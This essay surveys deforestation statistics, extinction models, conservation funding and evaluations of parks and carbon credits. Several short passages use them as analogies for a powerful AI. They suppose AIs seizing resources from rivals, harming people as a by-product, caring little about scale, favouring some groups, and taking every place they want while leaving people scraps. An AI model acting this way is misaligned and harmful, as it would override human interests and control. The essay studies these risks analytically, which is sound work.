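One explanation is speculation on land with no settled owner. In parts of Latin America, clearing or using public land helps people claim it. Suppose a claimant spends $10,000 clearing forest for a one-in-four chance of owning land worth $100,000 once the government builds a road. The expected gain is $15,000, even if the land never produces any beef. Someone who would rather keep the forest has little reason to leave it standing, because a rival may soon clear it and claim the land.

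Where people must clear land to own it, they may cut down the trees even on worthless soil. This is worse for the forest than the earlier example of 100 parcels, whose separate owners could leave their poorest land forested without losing it. Similarly, if several AIs had to occupy resources to stop rivals from taking them, they might destroy more than their production required.

Pendrill and colleagues describe other ways farming destroys forest without adding farmland. Farmers may clear land and then leave because the soil is too poor, or a boom in some crop may end before they plant it. Fires that ranchers light to clear weeds also spread into neighbouring forest. The ranchers gain nothing from the extra burned land, so even for them the loss of that forest is a by-product.

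### Why the totals differ

In *Global drivers of forest loss at 1 km resolution*, Sims, Stanimirova and colleagues (2025) divided the world into squares about a kilometre wide and assigned each one a main cause of tree loss, rather than looking for a particular product. Experts labelled the cause in sample squares using high-resolution images (Mongabay India, 2025). The researchers then trained an AI model to predict those labels from satellite images and data on population and the physical environment, and applied it to the rest of the world.

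The World Resources Institute, which built the map with Google DeepMind, has since extended it to 2025. It attributes 34% of all tree cover loss since 2001, or 182 million hectares, to causes that probably remove the forest for good. Permanent agriculture accounts for about 94% of that, and mines, oil wells, towns and roads account for most of the rest. The other 66% comes from causes such as wildfire, logging and shifting cultivation, after which trees often grow back. In shifting cultivation, farmers clear a plot, use it for a few seasons and then let it recover.

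The main cause of loss varies by region. Permanent agriculture caused 72% of the loss in Latin America, while shifting cultivation was the largest cause in Africa, at 50%. In Sweden, where foresters replant trees or let them regrow after felling, logging caused 98%. But a cause that usually allows regrowth can still destroy old habitat. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shifting cultivation removed 6.9 million hectares of primary forest (mature natural forest) that had not previously been part of the farming cycle.

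This map attributes about 32% of the world's tree cover loss to permanent agriculture, compared with Singh and Persson's 26% for crops, pasture and plantations. The two figures cover different years and treat mixed areas differently. If a cell lost 60 hectares of trees to pasture and 40 to fire, the kilometre map counts all 100 as agriculture, while DeDuCE can separate them. The Land & Carbon Lab (2025), which publishes the map's data, cautions that the map doesn't distinguish natural forest from planted trees, so a company that fells old oil palms to plant new ones can add to the total without clearing natural forest.

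Pendrill and colleagues' figure of 90–99% is compatible with both because it measures something different. It is a share of tropical deforestation, while the 26% is a share of all tree cover loss worldwide, including losses from Siberian wildfires and Swedish logging. Agriculture can cause nearly all tropical deforestation but only a minority of the tree loss that satellites detect worldwide.

Researchers also disagree about the long-term trend. Satellite data show tropical tree cover loss rising from about 9 million hectares a year in 2001–2010 to 12 million in 2011–2020. Government reports to the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization show deforestation falling from 14 million hectares a year to 10 million over the same period. Pendrill and colleagues suspect errors in both. The satellite method became better at detecting small disturbances, which makes the later losses look larger,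 and some countries probably overestimated their earlier losses.

The newest figures are from the World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (April 2026). The tropics lost 4.3 million hectares of primary rainforest in 2025, down from a record of about 6.7 million in 2024. The 2025 loss was still 46% higher than a decade earlier. Across all kinds of forest, the world lost 25.5 million hectares of tree cover, and fires caused 42% of that.

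Part of the fall in 2025 was a lull after an extreme year for fires, and much of the rest came from Brazil, which had strengthened enforcement of its forest laws. Brazil's loss of primary forest from causes other than fire fell by 41%, but the government's own monitoring found that deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by only 12% (Global Forest Watch, 2026). The government's system counts from August to July and ignores clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. Excluding small clearings explains little of the difference, because the satellite data used by Global Forest Watch still show a 39% fall without them. The different months may explain more. One year's percentage is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change, even when several systems agree that losses fell.

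### From cleared land to extinct species

When ranchers clear part of a species' range, the area where it lives, the species loses its populations there but may survive elsewhere. Hogue and Breon (2022), in *The greatest threats to species*, cite an analysis of 177 mammal species that had all lost at least 30% of their range. Well over a third had lost more than 80%. These percentages don't measure how close a species is to extinction, since a deer left with a fifth of a continent may be safe when a frog left with a fifth of one mountain is not.

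Ecologists often estimate the number of species a region can hold with the formula S = kA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, and k and z are constants fitted to real counts. With z at about 0.25, a common value, halving the habitat removes about 16% of the species in the long run, and clearing 90% of it removes about 44%. On average, each hectare cleared eliminates more species as the remaining habitat shrinks.

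The average doesn't show which land people clear. A species that lives only in one valley dies out when that valley becomes pasture, even if most of the region's forest remains. Studies that compare one forest with one nearby pasture can also miss much of the loss. Socolar, Mills and colleagues (2025) argue that the error is large in *Tropical biodiversity loss from land-use change is severely underestimated by local-scale assessments*. Suppose two valleys share five common birds, and each also has ten birds found nowhere else. If only the common birds can live in pasture, clearing both valleys removes ten of the 15 species in each valley, or 67%, but 20 of the 25 species across both, or 80%.

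Breaking up a habitat does further damage. Sun and wind dry out the edge of a forest, and some animals avoid it. Suppose a frog can't live within 100 metres of the edge. A square forest of 100 hectares then has 64 hectares that suit the frog. If roads and fields divide the same amount of forest into four equal squares, only 36 hectares suit it, and with 16 squares, only four hectares do. A satellite would record the same area of forest in all three cases.

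Separate patches also make it harder for animals to resettle places where their species has died out. The ecologist Richard Levins described this in 1969 with a model of a species living in many patches. Each year the species dies out in some patches, perhaps after a drought or disease, and animals from occupied patches settle in some of the empty ones. In the model, h is the share of the original patches that still have habitat, and p is the share where the species lives. The species disappears from occupied patches at a rate e, so losses total ep, and it settles empty ones at a rate cp(h − p), where c measures how well it spreads.

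Losses and gains balance when p = h − e/c. If h is no larger than e/c, the species can't replace its losses and eventually dies out, even though some good habitat remains. This is one way a survival threshold can arise. If e/c is 0.2, the species lives in 80% of the patches when all the habitat is intact, in 30% of the original patches when half is gone, and in none when only a fifth is left. The model treats all patches as equal and equally easy to reach, so it can't give the threshold for a real animal.

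A species can go extinct long after its habitat is cleared. Suppose the species disappears from 1% of its occupied patches each year and clearing leaves 15% of the original habitat, which is below the threshold. If the species starts in 80% of the remaining patches, it will still live in about 41% of them after a century and about 8% after 500 years. Ecologists call the extinctions still to come from past clearing an extinction debt.

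Someone who cares a little about this species might visit the forest after 50 years, find plenty of animals and see no reason to act. The delay also leaves time for a rescue, because restoring habitat to 30% of its original extent would put the species back above its threshold. Whether the species survives depends on whether anyone works out what is happening before the animals become rare.

The current rate of extinction can therefore be a poor guide to the damage already done. In Princeton University's *Trading Extinction?*, the conservation scientist David Wilcove said that the rate had fallen in recent decades but might soon rise steeply as more species-rich tropical countries expand their exports of crops and timber. The forecast comes from a model that he and his colleagues published in *Trajectories of biodiversity loss and extinction from trade globalization* (2025). They acknowledge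 that future changes in land use are hard to project.

### Ranking the threats, and separating harm by intention

Species face other dangers besides clearing. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened more than 45,000 studies and found 163 that compared at least two human causes of damage to nature. They ranked the causes according to which had done more harm in each comparison, so that a cause would not rank highly just because more people had studied it.

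Changes in the use of land and sea were the largest cause of loss overall, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting, fishing and logging, but the gap between them was too small to be statistically reliable. On land, land-use change was reliably ahead, while exploitation ranked first in the oceans. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking, so it is a poor guide to the main danger facing any particular species.

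Hogue and Breon studied 20,784 threatened species on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's database of extinction risk. Of these, 88.3% faced habitat destruction and 26.6% faced overexploitation. Many species face several threats, some of them minor, so Hogue and Breon also read the written explanations for a random sample of 2,155 species and identified the main threat to each. Habitat destruction was the main threat to 71.3% of the sample, overexploitation to 7.4%, and climate change to only 1.8%, though climate change may become more important.

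Hunting looks more important in *Using the IUCN Red List to map threats to terrestrial vertebrates*, which covers 23,271 species and identifies hunting and trapping as the most geographically widespread threat to mammals and birds. The two findings are compatible because an activity can be widespread without being the main reason most threatened species are in danger. People hunt over a very large area, including in uncleared forests. The map also leaves out plants, fish and insects.

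Hogue and Breon's definitions help with the question of intention, because the two count a threat as overexploitation only if people harvest the species itself. Logging a rare mahogany is overexploitation of the mahogany, but habitat destruction for a woodpecker that nested in it.

Habitat destruction, pollution and climate change are nearly always by-products of something else. By a rough count, they are together the main threat to about 78% of the sampled species. Invasive species and diseases, which often arrive as stowaways or escape from farms and gardens, bring the total to about 85%. Hunting for meat, collecting rare orchids and poisoning wolves to protect sheep are not incidental.

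The categories don't exactly separate intended harm from incidental harm. Fishing counts as exploitation, but a turtle that drowns in a shrimp net dies incidentally. People have also drained marshes to get rid of mosquitoes, destroying habitat in order to harm the insects living there. Even allowing for many such cases, most threatened species are probably in danger from people who were trying to do something else. This supports using habitat loss as a comparison for an AI that harms people without wanting to, though it doesn't show how likely such an AI is.

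### Harm that consumers never see

People can cause habitat loss on another continent. In *Nature* in February 2025, Wilcove and Alex Wiebe estimated how much 24 developed countries had reduced the ranges of forest animals abroad between 2001 and 2015. They combined trade data with satellite maps of deforestation and the ranges of more than 7,500 species, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). For example, if a country imports soy from recently deforested land, their method attributes to that country a share of the range that animals lost there.

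Consumption in 24 rich countries caused 13.3% of the world's range loss for forest-dependent vertebrates through deforestation abroad, according to Down To Earth's *Rich countries driving biodiversity loss in other nations through agricultural, forestry imports*. EcoWatch noted that this was in addition to the damage the countries did at home. Eighteen of them did more harm abroad than at home. For about a quarter of critically endangered species, foreign consumption caused more than half of the range loss. Countries mostly affected the tropical regions nearest to them, so the United States did the most harm in Central America, while Japan and China affected Southeast Asia.

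Madagascar was an exception. It accounted for almost half of the range loss that the 24 countries caused at long distances, and Wiebe and Wilcove suggested that deforestation for vanilla might be responsible. Dominic Martin and colleagues disputed this in *Nature* in April 2026. They argued that rice is the main cause of Madagascar's forest loss, because shifting cultivators clear forest to grow it. They said vanilla usually grows under shade trees, often on land already cleared for rice, as Wageningen University & Research's *Vanilla and biodiversity loss* (2026) explained. Maps reproduced in Wyss Academy's *Getting the diagnosis right* (2026) also show that vanilla grows only in the northeast. The range losses that Wiebe and Wilcove assigned to the United States extend well beyond that region.

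Wiebe and Wilcove answered with a two-page letter, *Reply to: Overestimating outsourced biodiversity loss may misguide policy* (2026), in the same journal. Both sides agree that forest animals in Madagascar are losing their habitat, and the criticism concerns the cause. If Martin and colleagues are right, the 13.3% is too high, and the claim about distant countries is weakened most. The results for Central America and Southeast Asia don't depend on vanilla, but the same error could occur wherever a global model attributes clearing to an export crop that farmers mostly grow elsewhere.

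Even without the error, 13.3% is a minority of the total. Pendrill and colleagues estimated that demand within the producing countries drives about three-quarters of the expansion of agriculture into tropical forests. Foreign buyers can therefore influence only part of that expansion, even through agreements such as the Amazon soy moratorium. The largest traders plan to leave the moratorium, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026).

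Trade makes it hard for people to act on weak concern. A shopper in Chicago might gladly pay a few cents more to spare a frog in Guatemala, but can't tell which packet of biscuits contains oil from the frog's forest. The choice can matter a lot, since *Food impacts on species extinction risks* (2025) reports that foods can differ about a thousandfold in their effect on extinction risk. The shopper's concern has no effect unless somebody traces the oil and labels the packet.

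### Clearing and killing: the Bornean orangutan

The Bornean orangutan, a great ape that lives only on Borneo, is one of the best-known victims of palm oil. Oil palm plantations have replaced large areas of its forest, and very few orangutans can live on a plantation with no other habitat. But causes other than clearing probably account for a substantial part of the decline.

In *Global Demand for Natural Resources Eliminated More Than 100,000 Bornean Orangutans* (2018), Maria Voigt and colleagues combined field surveys with satellite maps. They estimated how many orangutans lived in different parts of Borneo between 1999 and 2015. The population fell by more than 100,000. Numbers fell fastest where people had cleared the forest, but those areas accounted for only a small share of the total loss. Far more orangutans disappeared from forest that was still standing, including forest where loggers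 had taken only some of the trees.

The researchers concluded that something besides land-use change was reducing the population, and noted that hunting was consistent with the decline. Erik Meijaard and colleagues had already found evidence of hunting in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They interviewed nearly 7,000 villagers and estimated in 2011 that people had killed between 750 and 1,800 orangutans in the previous year. The estimate is rough because it depends on people's memories and their willingness to admit to a crime. But a female usually has one infant every seven or eight years, so even a few extra deaths each year can push a population into decline.

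An orangutan that starves after a company replaces its forest with oil palms is harmed incidentally, unlike one shot by a villager for meat or by a plantation worker for eating young palms. Clearing forest also leads to more shootings on plantations, because displaced apes look for food there. Crowding by animals that fled cleared land may also have killed some of the apes that disappeared from standing forest.

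The two causes therefore overlap, and the survey data can't separate them completely. But the data do show that leaving the trees standing is not enough to protect the orangutan. If a company gave up a valuable plantation site to spare the apes, hunters could still kill them, and would reach them more easily if loggers had built a road.

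## Surveys and budgets that show how much people care about other species

Most people would rather the orangutan survived, but saying so doesn't show how much they care. Researchers have roughly estimated the strength of this concern by looking at what people and governments spend on nature, and by asking people what they would pay to protect it.

### World spending on nature

The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* gives the broadest estimate, based on government accounts and financial data for 2023. Governments and private funders spent about $220 billion that year on "nature-based solutions", meaning work that protects, restores or sustainably uses ecosystems and also benefits people. Governments provided about 90% of the money.

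UNEP thinks the world must spend $571 billion a year by 2030, which it says is 0.5% of world output. That puts world output at about $114 trillion, so $220 billion is about 0.19% of it, or $27 for each person on Earth.

Much of that spending is only loosely connected to wild species. Governments spent $66 billion of it on farming, forestry and fishing that UNEP counts as sustainable, and more on wastewater and pollution. They spent $82 billion on protecting biodiversity and landscapes, which is a closer measure of concern for other species. That is 0.07% of world output, or about $10 a person. This figure is also rough, because UNEP assumes a fixed share of each type of government budget helps nature and uses the same shares for every country.

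Some national figures are lower. Britain's public sector spends about £700 million a year on conservation, or 0.031% of national output, down from 0.037% in 2008–09, according to *The current state, opportunities and challenges for upscaling private investment in biodiversity*. The same review puts the European Union's spending on biodiversity at €144 billion for 2014–2019, but almost half of that was the European Commission's spending within the EU, mostly through a farm policy that has done little to stop wildlife loss.

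UNEP also estimated that $7.3 trillion went to activities that directly damage nature, about 33 times as much as the $220 billion. The $7.3 trillion consists of $2.4 trillion in government subsidies, nearly half of them for fossil fuels, and $4.9 trillion in private loans, bonds and shares.

The private figure is very broad. UNEP's researchers used a tool that rates how much pressure each type of business puts on nature, and they counted finance for activities rated high or very high. The ratings don't account for anything a particular company does to limit the harm, and the total includes 88% of the finance for utilities. But the researchers left out harm through supply chains, so they probably understated the role of farming.

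Farm subsidies are a better comparison for habitat loss. Governments gave about $410 billion in farm subsidies that UNEP considers harmful, some because they raise crop prices and so encourage farmers to clear more land. That is five times what they spent on biodiversity and landscapes.

### Why a share of the budget is not a weight

The share equals the weight only for an agent with the simplest logarithmic values described earlier. If people had those values, $82 billion would imply a weight of about 0.07%.

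A household may spend little of its income on salt because salt is cheap, even though it would pay far more rather than go without. Protecting a species can be cheap too. If a government saves a frog by fencing one pond for $10,000, we learn only that it valued the frog at $10,000 or more.

Budgets also omit income that people give up. In the example of a hundred forest parcels, the single owner who kept the 20 poorest gave up $210,000 of a possible $5.05 million, or about 4%. When a government bans clearing, it pays only for enforcement, and the landowners bear most of the cost.

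People may also spend less when each decides alone than they would agree to spend together, as the hundred separate owners did, so what they give up can understate how much they care.

Other spending makes people seem to care more about other species than they do. A city may restore a marsh to prevent floods, and a government may protect lions because tourists pay to see them. UNEP's total includes $7.1 billion for biodiversity offsets, which developers fund because the law requires them to compensate for habitat they destroy.

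### Asking people what they would pay

Economists use stated-preference surveys to value things that aren't bought and sold. In one type, contingent valuation, an interviewer describes a programme, such as a plan to protect seabirds, and explains how people would pay for it. The interviewer then either asks for the most the person would pay or names a price and asks for a yes or no. Researchers can vary the price from person to person to work out how support falls as the price rises. The answers include the value people place on animals they never expect to see.

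The best-known survey followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which killed many seabirds and otters in Alaska. The economist Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the State of Alaska, interviewed 1,043 people across the United States about a plan to prevent another such spill. The median household was willing to make a single payment of about $31, or about a thousandth of a typical household's annual income. Across some 90 million households, that came to $2.8 billion.

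Exxon expected Alaska to produce such an estimate, so it hired economists to examine the method. The resulting study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay for a plan to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The researchers chose these numbers to match the range of bird deaths from real oil spills.

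The three groups offered averages of $80, $78 and $88. That is four cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third. This is scope insensitivity, when the amount people will pay hardly changes with how much they would get for it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that people in all three groups were reacting to the same mental image of a helpless bird drowning, its feathers soaked in oil. With the economist Jack Knetsch, he had also suggested that people in such surveys are buying moral satisfaction, which doesn't depend much on the number of birds.

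### Objections to the bird study

The economist Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that bad surveys produce this result and good ones can usually avoid it. According to Carson, a survey can go wrong when people take a vaguely described plan as a symbol of something larger, doubt that anyone would carry it out, or reject the distinction the researcher has in mind. For example, if one group hears that buying a forest will save two species and another hears that it will save five, people in the first group may reason that the other three species live in the same forest and will survive too.

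Carson also rechecked Kahneman's older report that people in Toronto would pay "only slightly" more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of 50%. By then, more than 30 other tests had compared separate groups of people, and Carson argued that surveys don't typically show scope insensitivity.

In 1994 the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out a flaw in the bird survey. People read in the survey that the birds at risk were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who thought in percentages would have seen little difference between the plans. A reader in the online discussion *Scope insensitivity* added that saved birds breed until they fill the available habitat, so saving a few or many might lead to the same population.

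We also shouldn't expect people to offer a hundred times as much money for a hundred times as many birds. A person who offers $80 for 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to offer for 200,000. Carson noted that economic theory implies only that people should pay more for more of something they still want. It doesn't specify how much more.

The dispute is unresolved. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. Their basic analysis was ambiguous about whether people would pay more to prevent larger spills. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and two other economists about whether the amounts people offer for the parts of a programme should add up to what they offer for the whole.

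People may also promise more than they would pay. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, recalled in a later foreword to Desvousges and colleagues that other researchers had compared survey answers with cash sales. For deer-hunting permits, the survey answers were off by 25%, 33% and zero in three experiments, and for strawberries there was no significant difference. But people know what strawberries are worth to them, whereas nobody has bought the survival of a seabird colony, so there is no real price to check the survey against.

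The surveys are therefore better evidence that people care than of exactly how much they care. Even Carson's 50% increase is small for protecting the fish of a whole province, which suggests that concern often grows much more slowly than the number of animals at stake. This resembles the fixed "slight preference" Greenblatt described. An AI whose concern for people worked this way might give little more to save eight billion people than to save a small town.

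### Elephants, turtles and snails

Concern for other species is also very uneven. The largest study of this, *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), compared the money each species received with its extinction risk on the Red List. It covers about 14,600 conservation projects. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion’s Share?* (2025), the projects date from 1992 to 2016 and received about $1.93 billion from 37 governments and private organizations.

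Only about 6% of the species that the Red List classes as threatened received any conservation funding, while 29% of the money went to species in its safest category, "least concern". Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many* reports that more than 500 projects were for gray wolves and brown bears, which are both in that category. Nearly 40% of the money for single-species projects went to just 47 species.

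Vertebrates received more than 80% of the funding, and plants and insects received about 6% each. Amphibians make up about a quarter of threatened vertebrates but received less than 3%. Seven species of marine turtle received 87% of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand species of lizard and snake are threatened.

Among mammals too, funding favors large species. Elephants, rhinoceroses and other large mammals received 86% of the mammal funding, while rodents and bats got very little, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation*, a follow-up article by Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues (2025), puts the funding for elephant research alone at more than $73.5 million, which exceeds the total for all 12,000 species of reptile. In some regions elephants have already filled the available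 habitat, and their managers give them contraceptives.

Neglect can also hide the danger a species is in. Freshwater snails and their relatives account for 30% of recently documented extinctions, but many of their Red List assessments are out of date. Nobody has assessed the extinction risk of more than 99% of known insect species. Alice Hughes, one of the researchers, told Lee (2025, *Who Gets the Lion's Share?*) that colleagues had often switched to other animals because theirs were hard to fund. Species that get little funding are studied little, so they may not appear to need it.

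These figures cover only part of conservation. The projects received about $77 million a year, less than a thousandth of what UNEP counts as government spending on biodiversity and landscapes. "No support" here means only that none of these projects was for a given species, so a threatened beetle with "no support" may still live in a national park.

Conservation spending and habitat protection also favour some species over others. The European Union's LIFE programme spent 468 times as much per known species on vertebrates as on invertebrates, as Mammola, Riccardi and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*. In the United States, a species' popularity on the internet affected its federal funding more than its official priority did, according to research described in *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*. *Global shortfalls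 in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* reports that 14% of threatened birds have adequate habitat protection, compared with less than 1% of threatened plants in the largest class of flowering plants.

Average concern for other species is therefore a poor guide to how people will treat any particular one. People have been fairly generous to elephants but not to snails. If an AI's concern were as selective, its treatment of people would depend heavily on whether they were among the species it favoured.

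### Far more than a millionth, and far more on the other side

A millionth of world output is about $114 million a year. Governments spend $82 billion on biodiversity and landscapes, about 720 times as much. People therefore give other species more than a millionth of their resources, and Christiano has used this point to argue that an AI might show people some kindness too.

The margin depends on which spending we count. The projects for particular species that Guénard and colleagues studied received only between one and two millionths of world output over those 25 years. The true figure is higher because their sample leaves out many funders, but some of the $82 billion surely pays for scenery, clean water and places to walk.

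Critics of this kind of argument reply that people devote much more to activities that harm animals than to protecting them. UNEP's figures support this, since harmful farm subsidies alone total $410 billion, compared with the $82 billion spent on protection. So people can give other species a weight well above a millionth and still cause a great deal of destruction.

Subtracting one sum from the other doesn't show that people's concern for nature is negative, because the harm is incidental. A rancher's loan pays for cattle and fences, and the rancher would be just as happy if the forest could survive beside them, so the size of the loan doesn't measure how little the rancher cares about monkeys.

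Spending on harm and spending on protection also can't be compared dollar for dollar. Suppose it costs $1,000 to clear a hectare of forest and $10 a year to guard one. A country that spends $3 million on clearing and $100,000 on guards clears 3,000 hectares and guards 10,000. It spends 30 times as much on clearing as on guarding, but guards more than three times as much forest as it clears. If nobody wanted to clear the guarded land, however, the $100,000 saves no forest.

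Subsidies are the most troubling part of the comparison, because a government could reduce some of the damage by spending less. Under the global biodiversity agreement, countries have promised to cut harmful incentives by at least $500 billion a year. UNEP warns that this is hard because powerful industries benefit from the subsidies and removing them can raise prices. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices in 2022, governments increased fossil fuel subsidies to protect households and businesses. Ending a subsidy may save the government money, but the people who lose by it can vote or hire lobbyists, unlike the animals the subsidy harms.

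## Evaluations of conservation measures against what would have happened anyway

Governments spend about $82 billion a year on biodiversity and landscapes, but part of that money goes to protecting forests that nobody was going to clear. Researchers measure what people's concern for other species achieves by comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the protection. By this test, national parks have saved much less habitat than their area suggests. Small teams working with nearly extinct birds have done better than some biologists predicted.

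### How to estimate what would have happened

Suppose a government creates a park, and clearing inside it falls from 2% of the forest a year to 1%. Clearing may have fallen even without the park, for example because the price of beef dropped that year and ranchers everywhere cleared less. Comparing the park with the land around it can mislead too. If the park covers a mountain and the surrounding land is a plain beside a highway, the mountain would have kept more of its trees even without the park.

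Remoteness is a confounder because it affects both where governments put parks and how much forest people clear. O'Garra, Martin and colleagues give the same example in *Selecting among counterfactual methods to evaluate conservation interventions* and describe several ways to address it. One is to assign protection at random, so that the protected and unprotected places differ only by chance. According to Mongabay's *Measuring what works in conservation* (2026), many researchers consider this the most robust way to establish a cause.

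The economist Seema Jayachandran and colleagues ran such a trial in Uganda and published it in 2017. They chose 60 of 121 villages at random and offered forest owners there about $28 a year for each hectare they left standing. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. The researchers found no evidence that the owners had moved their clearing to nearby land.

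Governments rarely choose the sites of parks at random, so researchers usually rely on matching. They compare each piece of protected land with an unprotected piece that has a similar slope, elevation and distance from the nearest road. Matching accounts only for measured differences. If villagers were defending a forest long before it became a park, and no dataset records this, researchers will attribute the results of the villagers' work to the park.

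Another method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a forest similar to the one in the park lost 2.5% of its trees a year before the park existed and 1.8% a year afterward. Clearing there fell by 0.7 percentage points without a park, so the park probably caused only 0.3 points of the one-point fall inside it. The method cancels out any fixed difference between the two forests, including differences nobody measured. It assumes that clearing in both would have changed by the same amount without the park. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the trends in the two forests in earlier years.

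### Protected areas on unwanted land

Conservationists have long complained that parks consist mostly of "rock and ice". Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested this in the 147 countries that had at least 100 square kilometres of protected land. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and identified which features made a square more likely to be protected.

Steep land was more likely to be protected in 107 countries and less likely in 25. Land far from roads was more likely to be protected in 108 countries and less likely in 26, and the result for distance from cities was similar. Most countries also favoured high ground. Countries were more evenly split on whether they favoured land that was poor for farming, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The strictest reserves tended to be on steeper and more remote land than protected areas with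 looser rules. Species-rich ecosystems were less likely than others to be protected in 80 countries and more likely in 50.

Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, estimated how much difference protection made. In 2000, natural vegetation covered about 94% of the world's protected land and 78% of its unprotected land, a gap of 16 points. The gap shrank to 4 points when they matched each protected square with the most similar unprotected one, using slope, elevation, ecological region, suitability for farming and distance from roads and cities. About three-quarters of the apparent benefit was therefore due to where the protected land was.

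Protected areas covered about an eighth of the world's land at the time, so the remaining 4 points amount to roughly 700,000 square kilometres of natural vegetation that would otherwise have been lost, an area larger than France. The estimated effect of protection was positive in 75% of countries. It was larger on flat land and near cities, where people had more reason to clear. A single snapshot of vegetation can't show when the land changed, but Joppa and Pfaff got similar results when they counted only parks created before 1980.

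Most governments have put parks where there would have been little farming anyway, so the parks prevent little clearing. The amount of land someone sets aside for others is therefore a poor measure of what they have given up. An AI could leave a large part of the Earth to people and still take every place it had a use for.

Parks can protect animals in ways that vegetation maps don't show, such as by keeping out hunters. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* compared losses of mammal species in places with different histories of protection, after adjusting for other differences. Places protected continuously since the 1970s had lost 10.3% of their mammal species, places protected later had lost 15.8%, and places never protected had lost 20.7%.

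The same comparison gives some evidence about leakage. If parks pushed hunters and farmers just over the boundary, the land around them should have lost more mammals than other unprotected land. It lost fewer, 16.8%, so the benefits may spread a little way beyond the park. *Impact of protected areas on deforestation in Madagascar from 2000 to 2023*, a planned evaluation, will also use zones around each park to look for displaced clearing. These zones can't reveal leakage to another region, such as when a company buys land 500 kilometres away instead.

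Results for individual countries are often modest and uncertain. Ethiopia's strictly protected areas lost about 25% less forest than matched land elsewhere, according to *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia’s protected areas*, but the margin of error ranges from almost no reduction to about 50%.

Land that was worthless when a government protected it can also become valuable, for example when a road is built or the price of gold rises. *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas* reports that mines continue to destroy forest inside protected areas, even when they have no permits. In *Identifying global hotspots of agricultural expansion into non-forest ecosystems*, three separate datasets showed that the conversion of protected land to farmland was increasing.

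Governments sometimes change the law to allow this by loosening a park's rules, shrinking it or abolishing it, which conservationists call downgrading, downsizing and degazettement. Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that 73 countries had made more than 3,700 such changes since 1892, most of them since 2000. The changes removed all protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened it on three times as much. About 62% of them involved mining, oil, large farms or other industrial development. Land that has kept its trees because nobody had a use for it can lose them when somebody finds one.

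### Forest carbon credits

Forest carbon credits perform worse than parks. Companies that want to offset their emissions buy credits from projects that protect forests. A project sells one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it expects to keep out of the air. Nobody can observe clearing that didn't happen, so the number of credits depends on a baseline, a forecast of how much forest would disappear without the project.

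Suppose a project forecasts that 1,000 hectares of its forest would disappear over ten years without protection. Only 200 hectares disappear, so it sells credits for the carbon in the other 800. But similar forest with no project loses 300 hectares over the same period. The project therefore saved about 100 hectares, and seven out of eight credits are for forest that would have survived anyway.

O'Garra and colleagues describe how disputes over these baselines caused upheaval in the market for voluntary credits. In one of the studies behind the upheaval, published in *Science* in 2023, Thales West and colleagues examined 26 project sites in six countries. They used a method called synthetic control, comparing each site with a weighted mix of unprotected areas where earlier deforestation had followed a similar path. They found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation,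 and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Verra, which certifies most such credits, objected that the comparison areas did not properly represent conditions at the projects.

The Uganda trial shows that paying people to keep their trees can work, so payment itself is probably not the main problem. A project earns more if it predicts more clearing, and a buyer who wants cheap offsets has little reason to object. A high forecast does nothing to protect the forest, though the forest's protection is the only interest in the deal that depends on an accurate one.

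### Species that conservation kept alive

We can also judge conservation by counting the extinctions it has prevented. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, looked for species that would have disappeared from the wild between 1993 and 2020 if all efforts to save them had stopped in 1993. Most of their candidates had fallen below 250 mature individuals, still faced threats and had received help. After consulting experts on each species, they listed 39 birds and 21 mammals.

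Panels of 28 evaluators for birds and 26 for mammals then estimated the chance that each species would have died out. They worked separately and anonymously, discussed the results on conference calls, and could then revise their answers. The lower total counts species for which the middle estimate was at least 90%, and the higher total counts those above 50%. Both totals include nine species that the Red List had classed as extinct in the wild during the period, which would have died out completely without captive breeding.

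By this method, conservation prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions. Another 15 species went extinct, or very probably did. Without conservation, about three or four times as many species would have gone extinct.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the evaluators, many of whom work for conservation organisations, also wrote the paper. Some of the extinctions counted as prevented may only have been postponed. The total includes the vaquita, a small Mexican porpoise, of which only six known individuals remained in September 2018. On the other hand, Bolam and colleagues counted only birds and mammals, and they may have missed species whose decline was stopped earlier.

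About 65% of the identified birds live only on islands. Invasive species threatened 78% of the birds, and controlling them was the most common remedy. Killing the rats on an island takes money and skill, but nobody has to give up land. Farming was a more common threat to the mammals, affecting 75% of them, and hunting affected the same share.

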